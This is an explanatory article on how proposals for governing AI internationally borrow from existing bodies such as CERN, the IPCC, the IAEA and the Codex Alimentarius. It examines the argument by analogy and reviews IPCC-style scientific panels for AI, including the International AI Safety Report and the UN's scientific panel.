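# Analogies to existing international bodies in proposals for governing AI

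## Which international bodies are proposed as models for AI, and what does such a proposal claim?

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally often take an existing international organisation, the "model body", as their pattern. Researchers, company heads and politicians have called for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory; an "IPCC for AI", after the panel that assesses climate science; or an "IAEA for AI", after the agency that inspects nuclear material. Each phrase rests on an analogy, a claim that because two things are alike in some respects, what holds for one holds for the other.

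People propose international bodies for AI because its effects cross borders. People in one country can use a system that a company built in another, and an accident or misuse can do harm in places whose governments had no say over the system. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) add that states stand to gain much from fast AI development, so each may hesitate to regulate its own companies while its rivals do not. The researchers also expect the economic benefits to go mainly to rich countries unless someone acts to spread them more widely.

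In their review for the Institute for Law & AI, *International AI Institutions* (2023), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos distinguish five routes to governing AI internationally: regulating it at home and letting the effects spread abroad, applying existing international law as it stands, having existing organisations take AI on, founding a new organisation modelled on an old one, and inventing something without precedent. Analogies to existing bodies belong mostly to the fourth route. Maas and Villalobos warn that this route may be harder than its advocates suppose, because in recent decades states have tended to extend the institutions they have rather than create new ones.

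### The three usual model bodies

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva whose member states pool money and scientists to study the basic structure of matter. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953 (CERN, *Member states*), and Slovenia became its 25th member in June 2025 (CERN, 2025). CERN has no authority over physics research elsewhere.

Two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It convenes scientists to assess the published research on climate but does no research of its own. Its member governments approve the summaries of these assessments, and it cannot oblige any government to act on the findings.

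The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, sets safety standards and applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI systems, draws on the IAEA as a model, with reservations. According to the paper, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened the agency's role.

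| Body | Founded | Members | Function | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1954 | 25 states | Joint research in particle physics | Runs its own laboratory; none over research elsewhere |
| IPCC | 1988 | 195 governments | Assessment of climate science | None; its reports inform governments |
| IAEA | 1957 | About 180 states | Promotion of peaceful nuclear technology, safety standards, safeguards | Inspects where a state has accepted safeguards; can report a breach to the UN Security Council |

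The three models differ most in the last column. A proposal for a CERN for AI is a call for governments to spend money together, while a proposal for an IAEA for AI is a call for them to let inspectors in.

Calls for AI versions of such bodies began around 2017. Some of the best known, each with its model body, are:

- 2017: Gary Marcus (CERN)
- 2018: Philipp Slusallek (CERN); Nicolas Miailhe (IPCC); the governments of France and Canada (IPCC)
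- 2019: Luke Kemp and colleagues (IPCC)
- 2021: Simon Chesterman (IAEA)
- May 2023: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (IAEA); Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (IPCC); The Elders (IAEA)
- June 2023: António Guterres (IAEA)
- August 2023: Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (IPCC)
- July 2024: Ursula von der Leyen (CERN)
- July 2025: *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) (IAEA)
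- August 2026: *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization)

The cluster of proposals in mid-2023 followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months before. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were then among OpenAI's leaders, so one of the most prominent calls for inspection came from a company that would itself be inspected. Guterres spoke as UN Secretary-General, The Elders are a group of former world leaders, and von der Leyen heads the European Commission. Microsoft, too, published a report that discusses the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and the Bank for International Settlements in turn as institutional analogies.

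Few proposals call for an exact copy of an existing body. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (United Nations University, 2023) holds that no existing model can be "copy-pasted" to AI and finds the proposals made by then weak on enforcement and slow to adapt. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws lessons from a range of bodies and treaties but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most analyses that borrow a function from the IAEA also stress how far nuclear technology and AI differ, and the likelier outcome may be a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single body above them. The usual claim is therefore that AI needs a body that resembles the model body in some function,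 and what the claim means depends largely on which function is intended.

### Starting from functions

Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that includes academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, start by asking what work on AI might need to be done internationally. They identify eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing the most advanced systems, and spreading access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries carry them out, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute, the computing power and chips on which AI runs.

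They then looked at who was already performing these functions in mid-2023 and found the coverage thin. The OECD, the G7 and some others had begun to build consensus, and two standards organisations had started on norms. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They found little or nothing on implementation, oversight or certification. To fill the gaps, they grouped the functions into four institutional models, and only then brought in existing organisations as precedents.

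The first is a Commission on Frontier AI (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). It would convene experts to establish what is known about the risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate change and a similar panel does for the ozone layer. However, research on the risks of advanced AI is scarce, and the experts would have no established discipline like climate science to shield them from political pressure.

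An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they do. The precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. But agreeing on international standards takes a long time, and AI changes quickly. States also need a reason to join, and because billions of people already use AI, someone has to decide which systems the rules cover.

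A proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced systems and makes them available to countries that lack them. Its models include Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's bank of reactor fuel. But a system useful for medicine or software may be just as useful for an attack, so distributing it widely could also spread the danger. Access alone would also do little for a country that lacks the schooling, infrastructure and local firms to use the technology.

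The last of the four, an AI Safety Project, would bring together researchers, engineers and computing power on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would need access to companies' most valuable systems, which the companies have strong reasons to protect, and it might draw safety researchers away from the firms where their work matters most.

Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best one, and they leave open whether new or existing organisations should do the work. But they start with a function, so the model body serves as evidence that states have managed such a task before. A proposal that starts with the body can easily adopt everything the body does, along with a view of AI that suits that body.

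Maas and Villalobos use seven models to classify 35 institutions commonly invoked in writing on AI, 24 that they think deserve more attention, and 49 proposals for new AI bodies.

| Institutional model | Purpose | Common examples | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish shared knowledge of a problem | IPCC | Intergovernmental Panel on AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring states closer on how to respond | Climate treaty conferences, OECD, G7, G20 | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation |
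| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules | World Trade Organization, ICAO, IAEA | Trager and others' International AI Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous production or spread | IAEA safeguards, export-control groups | Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Warn of and contain crises | Financial Stability Board | Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board |
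| International joint research | Pursue a common scientific goal | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | Slusallek's CERN for AI |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Share a technology with those who lack it | Gavi, IAEA fuel bank | Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative |

The IAEA appears in three of the seven rows, and its 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is mentioned as a pattern for a fourth, emergency response. An "IAEA for AI" can therefore mean different things. Altman and his co-authors wanted an authority that can inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The Elders also wanted safety rules, but they invoked the agency as a way of sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries too, which a government might accept while refusing inspections.

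CERN is no clearer as a model. Slusallek had in mind an open laboratory in which data and knowledge flow freely, while other proposals in the same category call for a single secure facility with a monopoly on the most advanced research, which would release results only after proving them safe.

### The argument in five steps

A phrase like "an IAEA for AI" implies an argument that its users seldom write out. The full argument is as follows, where B is the model body and X is what it deals with.

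1. AI resembles X in certain respects.
2. Body B dealt with X.
3. B worked because of conditions C.
4. Conditions C hold for AI.
5. So a body like B would work for AI.

Conditions C are the political and technical circumstances that let a body be founded and do its work. For the IAEA, X is nuclear technology, and C might include the physical scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium and the great powers' wish to keep nuclear weapons to themselves. For CERN, X is particle physics, and C might include the price of accelerators, which no single European country wanted to pay, and the lack of any immediate commercial or military use for the results.

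People usually state only steps 1 and 2, which suggest a candidate by identifying a body that handled a somewhat similar problem. The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is a causal claim about history, and it is difficult to establish because there has been only one IAEA and we cannot observe the Cold War without it. Step 4 is a claim about the present that people can check. Once both are established, the resemblance in step 1 hardly matters except where it is a resemblance in C. For example, AI may be as dangerous as uranium, but that supports inspection only if danger was one of the reasons inspection worked. It may well have been, since fear brings governments to negotiate, but danger does not make a computer program countable.

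The conclusion can be false even if every premise is true, because the list of conditions may be incomplete. A body may have depended on something so ordinary at the time that nobody thought to write it down.

Policy researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a programme that succeeded in one country will succeed in another. In 2017, Martin Williams of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government devised a method for this called mechanism mapping. The researcher sets out how a policy is supposed to produce its effect, lists the assumptions at each stage and compares them with the facts of the new place. Wright (2023) applied the method to CERN in *CERN to CERN for AI Mechanism Mapping*, a project from a course on AI governance. Wright found some of the proposals vague about whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable, and warned that the comparison can create "a false sense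 that we know how to implement" a suitable organisation.

Proposals often leave step 1 unstated. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, Maas calls this a reflected analogy: naming an organisation as a model implies a comparison between AI and whatever that organisation deals with. Calling for an IAEA for AI, for example, suggests without argument that AI is something like enriched uranium. According to Maas, such comparisons shape people's views on which of AI's problems need global governance, and whether new organisations are necessary and possible to set up. A reflected analogy can be sound, but it is harder to question than an explicit one because nobody has stated it.

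### Where critics press

Most critics dispute either the resemblance (step 1) or the claim that the old conditions hold for AI (step 4), judging by the objections that Maas and Villalobos collected.

Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda dispute the resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. They write that regulating AI indiscriminately would be like regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself, whereas nuclear rules apply to particular materials and weapons. *Analysis of key AI analogies* makes the broadest version of this objection. It compares AI with climate change, electricity and nuclear fission, among others, and finds that no precedent closely matches AI across more than 50 features that bear on governance. That is probably true, but it is a weaker objection than it seems, because Step 1 requires only that the two be alike in certain respects, and any two technologies will differ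 in most others. A difference counts against the proposal when it affects one of the conditions on which the old body depended.

The objections to step 4 are therefore more specific. Roberts points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC took its formal shape, and that AI has no comparable groundwork. Drexel and Depp accept for the sake of argument that IAEA-style inspection of AI might work technically, but doubt that states would ever agree to anything so intrusive. Sepasspour and Law point out that the IAEA took forty years to develop, which is a long time in AI. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of weapons after the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger powers of verification, meaning the power to check that a party keeps to an agreement, only in 1997.

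Supporters of a new body can answer that some conditions could change. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might join if membership brought access to advanced systems or computing power. They also note that training advanced AI takes so much computing power that large efforts may be easier to detect than secret programs in other fields. That may change as costs fall every year.

Steps 2 and 3 get much less attention. People on both sides tend to assume that the model body succeeded and say little about why. Maas and Villalobos concede that their review often describes institutions without judging how well they work, and they suggest further study of the imperfect record of many treaties. Without knowing why the IPCC or CERN worked, an advocate cannot say whether a similar body would work for AI.

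Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist, fears that central control over advanced AI would entrench the companies that already lead and favour malicious actors willing to steal the systems. Someone could accept all five steps of the argument and still agree with him that nobody should create the proposed body.

### A worked example: a Codex for AI

The Codex Alimentarius, Latin for "food code", is a collection of international food standards. Maas and Villalobos list the commission that writes it among the institutions that the AI literature rarely mentions and that might be worth studying. No famous campaign promotes the Codex as a model for AI, so it is a good case for testing the argument apart from any slogan.

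Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization, set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963, according to *Our role in contributing to Codex standards for alternative proteins*, a page by GFI, a non-profit that observes the commission's meetings. Its members are 188 states and the European Union, according to FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025). The FAO says the commission's purpose is to protect consumers' health and "ensure fair practices in the food trade".

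Food and AI services both reach people who cannot judge their safety. Producers of both sell in many countries and face different rules in each, and some hazards arise during production, long before the buyer sees anything. On these points, a common international standard looks as sensible for AI as for food. But the comparison treats AI as a product, and Maas notes that product-safety rules may fail to address risks that arise while a system is still in development, and that they deal poorly with damage to fundamental rights that is hard to describe as harm to a consumer. The comparison fits a medical chatbot better than a system whose developers worry about losing control of it in the laboratory.

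Codex seems to have largely dealt with its problem. FoodNavigator cites a Codex text on managing food hazards, known as HACCP, which businesses use around the world and many countries have written into law. *Bringing Global Food Safety Standards to Local Food Systems*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions the commission's reputation for being slow and caring more about trade than consumers, but praises it for acting fast on hygiene in traditional markets.

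The third step is to explain why Codex standards matter although they are voluntary, and part of the reason is legal. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, says that members "shall base" their measures on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the benchmark for food. A country that follows Codex is legally safe, but one that wants a stricter rule has to support it with a risk assessment or it could lose a dispute.

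A second agreement, on technical barriers to trade (the TBT Agreement), covers matters such as labelling and produced the best-known case. European rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species, and Peru, which exported another, complained. Codex Alimentarius' *Trade* describes how the dispute depended on a voluntary 1981 Codex standard for canned sardines, which the WTO recognised as the relevant international standard. The standard helped Peru win the case in 2002 and overturn the European regulation.

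Food is also a physical good that arrives at a port or border post, where officials can hold a consignment, test a sample in a laboratory and turn the whole lot away. An exporter who ignores the importing country's rules can lose the shipment, which gives the exporter's own government a reason to bring its rules into line.

The argument runs into difficulty at the fourth step, because the SPS Agreement does not cover AI. The TBT Agreement comes closer. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) examines it as a forum for national AI rules, at a time when WTO discussion of AI mostly concerned electronic commerce. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) considers how it could make those rules more transparent and less fragmented. But the TBT Agreement applies to goods, so it can cover the software in a car, a toy or a medical scanner. An AI service used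 over the internet falls under a separate agreement on services, which has nothing as strong as the SPS Agreement's endorsement of Codex.

Such a service also does not pass through a border post. *Analysis of key AI analogies* contrasts AI with electricity and observes that AI travels over existing data networks as ordinary internet traffic. When a lawyer in Nairobi asks a chatbot in a Virginia data centre to draft a contract, the lawyer imports a service that no official could have held for testing. If the developer has published the system for download, there may be no supplier to turn away either. A company can replace the system behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a tin of fish stays the same after a laboratory tests it. The sardine standard was 21 years old when it decided the case, and an AI standard of that age would be older than every system it was used to judge.

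An advocate of an AI Codex could reply that states can control access to their markets at another point. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of AI, with trade barriers against countries that lack a certificate and against products containing AI from those countries. Ho and colleagues compare this to aviation, where states refuse flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. In practice, states would apply the checks to companies through their local offices, their contracts with business customers, and the app stores and cloud providers that carry their services. This could work quite well against a large firm that wants access to the market, but it would do little about a free system that an unknown group had put online.

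Standards could also spread because they are useful, without compliance being a condition of access. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* argues along these lines for shared, machine-readable descriptions of AI risk that would work alongside national laws. It warns that standards can shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries if complying costs too much.

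The comparison with Codex supports only the conclusion that a commission could write AI standards and that willing governments could adopt them. To influence unwilling governments, it would also need an agreement that gives the standards legal weight and some point at which a state can refuse an AI service. AI has neither on a global scale. Advocates have some reason for hope about the agreement, because Codex had been writing standards for more than thirty years before the SPS Agreement gave them weight in trade law in 1995. But states already had ports and customs officers to refuse food imports when Codex began.

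## Would a scientific panel like the IPCC suit AI?

Unlike a standards commission, a scientific panel does not need legal weight or control over markets, because it only tells governments what researchers know. Governments have already set up two such panels for AI. Both work much faster than the IPCC, largely because they skip the steps in which governments shape the text. Whether skipping those steps was wise depends on why the IPCC became influential.

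### How the IPCC makes an assessment

In the IPCC, the word "panel" means the 195 member governments, whose delegates meet twice a year. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), describes how they and the scientists divide the work. She has studied the IPCC since 2008, through more than 40 interviews and by watching some of its sessions. An assessment goes through four stages:

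1. Governments decide to produce a report, take part in defining its scope and approve its outline. At the start of each cycle they also elect a bureau, a group of experts who lead the work.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. Bureau members choose among them by expertise, region and gender, and governments approve the final lists.
3. The authors, several hundred unpaid researchers in three working groups, assess the published literature on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it. They revise their drafts after comments from outside experts and from governments.
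4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers, a short statement of the main findings, and approve it line by line. They decide by consensus, and a government that still disagrees can ask the meeting to record its view.

A full cycle takes five to eight years. The IPCC has completed six since 1988 and is now on its seventh.

The line-by-line approval draws the most complaints. Delegates have reworded some passages and removed others, and the press has reported on these negotiations more often in recent years. At one session in 1995, observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to slow the meeting. The IPCC then restricted outside groups' right to intervene.

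Hughes nevertheless thinks governments use the reports largely because they are involved in the process. To comment on a draft, officials have to learn the material and settle a national position, and by the end they feel the result is partly theirs. A government that has approved a sentence also finds it harder to dispute that sentence later in a negotiation. The benefit is uneven, however, because only around 40 of the roughly 120 governments that attend the plenary meetings take an active part in decisions. Many of the absent or silent ones are developing countries that have no national climate assessment and rely on the IPCC's.

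The timing also helped, because the first report came out in 1990, as governments were starting to negotiate a climate treaty. They concluded the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. The IPCC had a large published literature to assess, a subject that changed slowly enough for long assessment cycles, governments willing to spend staff time on drafts, and negotiators who needed its findings. Advocates of an IPCC for AI have to show that AI meets these conditions or that a panel could work without them.

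### The proposal of October 2023

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) two weeks before the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then ran another AI company, Inflection, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that lawmakers do not understand AI well enough to regulate it and need an impartial body to tell them which systems exist, what those systems can do and how they might develop over the next three years.

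A week later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out the design. The other signatories were Ian Bremmer, Jason Matheny, Philip Zelikow, Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two of the seven therefore ran companies whose systems the panel would assess. They listed seven principles:

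- The panel should include experts from around the world.
- Scientists should lead it, free of commercial bias.
- It should deal only with safety and security.
- It should protect companies' intellectual property, so that they feel able to share details.
- It should not acquire power to regulate or make policy.
- It should be able to develop internationally recognised benchmarks.
- It should have stable funding that leaves its analysis independent.

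Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel of researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and presented this as the IPCC's way of working. They thought the IPCC avoided conflicts of interest by not doing its own research or proposing policies. But diplomats approve the outline, authors and summary of IPCC reports. The proposal therefore copies the IPCC's function while leaving out much of its structure.

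The two sides disagree about why the IPCC worked, which is step 3 of the argument by analogy. If it succeeded because scientists kept politics at a distance, IPAIS takes that separation further. If Hughes is right that governments trust the IPCC's findings because they helped produce them, IPAIS lacks the main cause of the IPCC's success.

The sixth principle also goes beyond the IPCC's role. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to use agreed measurements of AI and to help produce them where none exist. Climate scientists already had thermometer records and measurements of carbon dioxide when the IPCC began, so it could start by assessing other people's work.

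### Speed, private evidence and scientific agreement

An IPCC-length cycle that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would end between late 2027 and late 2030. By then, much of the early evidence would concern systems that nobody used any more, so a panel on AI has to work faster. But the IPCC's long cycle leaves time for extensive review of the drafts, as Tony Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

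Peer review causes a similar difficulty, because AI researchers often publish important work without it to get results out quickly. A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed research would miss much of what matters, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If it also accepted other work, it would have to judge the quality of each source itself.

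An AI panel modelled on the IPCC would see only part of the evidence. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere, but AI companies hold the results of their own tests, data on how people use their systems and much of the record of what goes wrong. Suleyman and Schmidt expected that companies would start reporting to a trusted body before any law required it, and that the panel could otherwise collect public information. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to study advanced systems, could receive confidential data from companies and pass it on with the sensitive details removed. One participant in the workshop behind their paper saw real interest in this among companies.

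Neither idea gives a panel the right to demand information. A company could share only its flattering results, and the panel would have difficulty telling. Governments could change this with reporting requirements, which Pouget and colleagues mention, but the panel would then depend on laws in the few countries where the leading companies are based.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani separates two tasks that the IPCC combines. Evidence synthesis collects and organises what studies have found, and consensus formation brings a field to general agreement based on that evidence. He thinks AI has a good example of synthesis but nothing that forms consensus, and he wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on consensus formation.

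The IPCC's authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may set out competing interpretations. Bommasani thinks AI researchers could use similar methods on particular questions without agreeing on everything.

A panel like the IPCC seems feasible for questions about existing AI systems, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. Governments also want to know how dangerous the systems of the next few years will be. Climate scientists base their projections on physics they largely agree on, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what more powerful systems will be able to do. Pouget and colleagues expect that assigning likelihoods to future scenarios would be especially open to political pressure. A panel can still help by explaining what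 each side of a dispute bases its view on. This is less than the IPCC offers on the causes of warming, but more useful to ministers than competing open letters.

### Political buy-in and rigour

Pouget and colleagues drew on a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They concluded that no single institution could be quick, rigorous, comprehensive and acceptable to most governments at once. A report limited to the dangers of advanced AI might put off countries such as China and France, which they saw as more worried about missing the economic benefits. A broader report would bring those countries in, but it would take longer and give governments more to argue about.

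One proposal would divide the work between the UN and a separate body. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists produce reports together over several years on a wide range of benefits and risks. The separate body would publish a report at least once a year on only the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would control the text. The two would cooperate, for example through a formal agreement under which the UN requested the annual report as an input, but neither would wait for the other.

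For the second report, they considered three hosts outside the UN. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, had the strongest record of producing such reports, but China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The network of AI safety institutes had the expertise but an even narrower membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, carried less geopolitical baggage but had less reliable funding.

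Pouget and colleagues also advised against copying the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply it with data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this arrangement works because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids questions of economic benefit and safety standards, and it has only 31 member countries.

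In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine both qualities in one institution. Their plan, written while the UN was negotiating its panel, has three layers. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people without current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report. Every six months, four working groups would send the committee material on capabilities and risks, social and economic impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. A council of 40 states, elected by the UN General Assembly, would approve the experts and the final report.

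The main difference from the IPCC is the voting rule. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 states) voted to change it. A state that objected alone could add a dissenting footnote, but it could not hold up a sentence for hours, as one determined delegation can in the IPCC. Companies would have an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. This would bring in some knowledge from inside the companies without putting them in charge of the drafting.

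The rule also has drawbacks. Twenty-seven governments could overrule the scientists on a finding, and 14 could block approval of the whole report. The council could also adopt a report over the objections of the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose systems. That report would appear on time but carry little weight in the country that objected.

### The case against any such panel

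The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the IPCC itself as a model in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published soon after the Bletchley summit. It cites critics who think that the IPCC stresses risks and plays down uncertainty and good news, that pressure to conform pushes sceptics aside, and that governments fill author teams with scientists who share their politics. The institute also fears that an AI panel could grow into an authority that must approve new systems before companies may sell them. It sees a step in that direction in an agreement at the summit for leading companies to test their most advanced systems under government supervision before release.

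Pouget and colleagues note that other critics accuse the IPCC of the opposite bias, saying its predictions have been too optimistic because governments had to compromise on them. Both charges could be true of different findings, but the charge of optimism fits better with a procedure that has to satisfy every objecting government. For AI, though, the worry about pessimism has some support. When Yoshua Bengio's team produced an interim report on AI safety in 2024, the Irish member of its advisory panel recorded a concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative".

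Bommasani describes IPCC procedures that are relevant to the complaint about groupthink. Authors may publish alternative interpretations, reports go through several rounds of outside review, and a council of science academies independently examined the whole procedure in 2010. These safeguards help dissenters who are already taking part, but they do little for sceptics who were never nominated.

The institute's criticism of author selection is partly right but overstated. Hughes reports that some scientists from developing countries complained to the 2010 review about officials who put political considerations ahead of qualifications when nominating authors. But after nominations, the bureau chooses authors by expertise, publication record and balance. In her account, the more common problem is that many governments nominate nobody. Only half of the developing countries nominated authors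 for the IPCC's fourth assessment, compared with more than 90 per cent of developed ones.

The feared drift towards licensing has not happened so far. Suleyman and colleagues had ruled out regulatory powers, and neither of the bodies that governments later created can approve or ban anything. A government could still use a panel's findings to justify a licensing law, but its own legislature would decide whether to pass it.

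### Copies of the IPCC in other fields

The best evidence on whether the IPCC's design works elsewhere comes from biodiversity. In 2012, governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which supporters called the IPCC of biodiversity. Governments kept the IPCC's main structure, in which they define the scope of assessments and approve the summaries, but loosened the rest. IPBES forms and dissolves working groups as needed, examines summaries in less detail, and accepts indigenous knowledge and reports that have not been peer-reviewed. An IPBES assessment takes about three years, according to Oweke.

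Pouget and colleagues think that the added flexibility made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. A 2019 review suggested that it should do more to engage important stakeholders and feed its findings into policy. Pouget and colleagues also note that no similar effort since the IPCC has had the same traction. Government approval is evidently not enough to make a panel influential. IPBES may have had less influence partly because it arrived twenty years after the main biodiversity treaty, so its first report came too late to inform the treaty's negotiation. Its methods are still admired, and Hughes found that people in the IPCC now look to IPBES for lessons.

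Her own report concerns antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs that should kill them. She prepared a draft for a workshop in Lagos in April 2025, where participants discussed what a planned panel on resistance could learn from earlier panels. She advises the planners to find out first who holds the relevant knowledge and who will have to act on it, and then to involve both groups in producing the reports, rather than copy the IPCC outright. The IPCC involves governments so deeply because governments negotiate climate agreements. If others have to act on drug resistance, the planners should ask whether they need an intergovernmental panel at all.

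Many of the people who know most about a dangerous AI system, and many of those who would have to act on a finding about it, work for a small number of companies. The IPCC draws most of its authors from universities and government agencies and a smaller share from elsewhere, including the private sector, and it accepts only non-profit organisations as observers. An AI panel set up the same way would have few authors from the AI companies, and bringing in many more would threaten the independence that gives its findings value.

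Hughes also warns that inviting poorer countries does not by itself enable them to take part. The IPCC has a fund for travel, but some delegates who depend on it have had to leave before the end when sessions ran over. Authors have lacked access to journals or a reliable internet connection, and some have dropped out because they had no research assistants. Technical staff have mostly worked at the institution of the co-chair from a developed country, whose networks and ideas then dominated the report. These problems would probably be worse in AI, where expertise and computing power are concentrated in even fewer places.

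### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union backed a British plan for a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the resulting International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in New Delhi.

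The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well developers can test them and reduce those risks. It leaves out other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN. Britain's AI Safety Institute provided the staff.

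Like the IPCC, the team assesses what others have published and does no research of its own. Unlike the IPCC, it does not rely mainly on peer-reviewed work. Bommasani says the team judges sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they present their methods and limitations. Governments' nominees can comment and register dissent, as the Irish representative did, but the British government gave the chair full control of the text. This let the team produce its interim version within about six months of the summit.

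Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He advises against also asking the team to form a scientific consensus, because the writing already takes more than a hundred people many months. Pouget and colleagues saw weaknesses in the report's political standing, since Britain had set the procedure alone, most of the participating countries were rich, and the report had only a one-year mandate and no permanent home. The report has continued with a second edition, but the procedure still gives governments little reason to feel bound by the findings.

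### The UN's scientific panel

By then the UN was planning a panel with a broader mandate and wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adopting the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. "Critics and supporters alike" called the panel an IPCC for AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

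Under the resolution, 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Each year they publish a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can issue briefs on particular subjects between reports. They do not cover military uses.

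Choosing the members took about six months. The UN's telecommunications agency, its office for digital technologies and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington writes that the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them and the General Assembly voted to appoint them for a term that began on 12 February 2026. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

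The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI. Its delegate called the selection of members "nontransparent" and said the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel can only publish reports and has no authority over AI. But the complaint about selection does point to a drawback of limiting governments' role. IPCC member governments nominate authors and approve the lists, whereas governments could only propose candidates for the UN panel and then vote on the 40 names the Secretary-General had picked.

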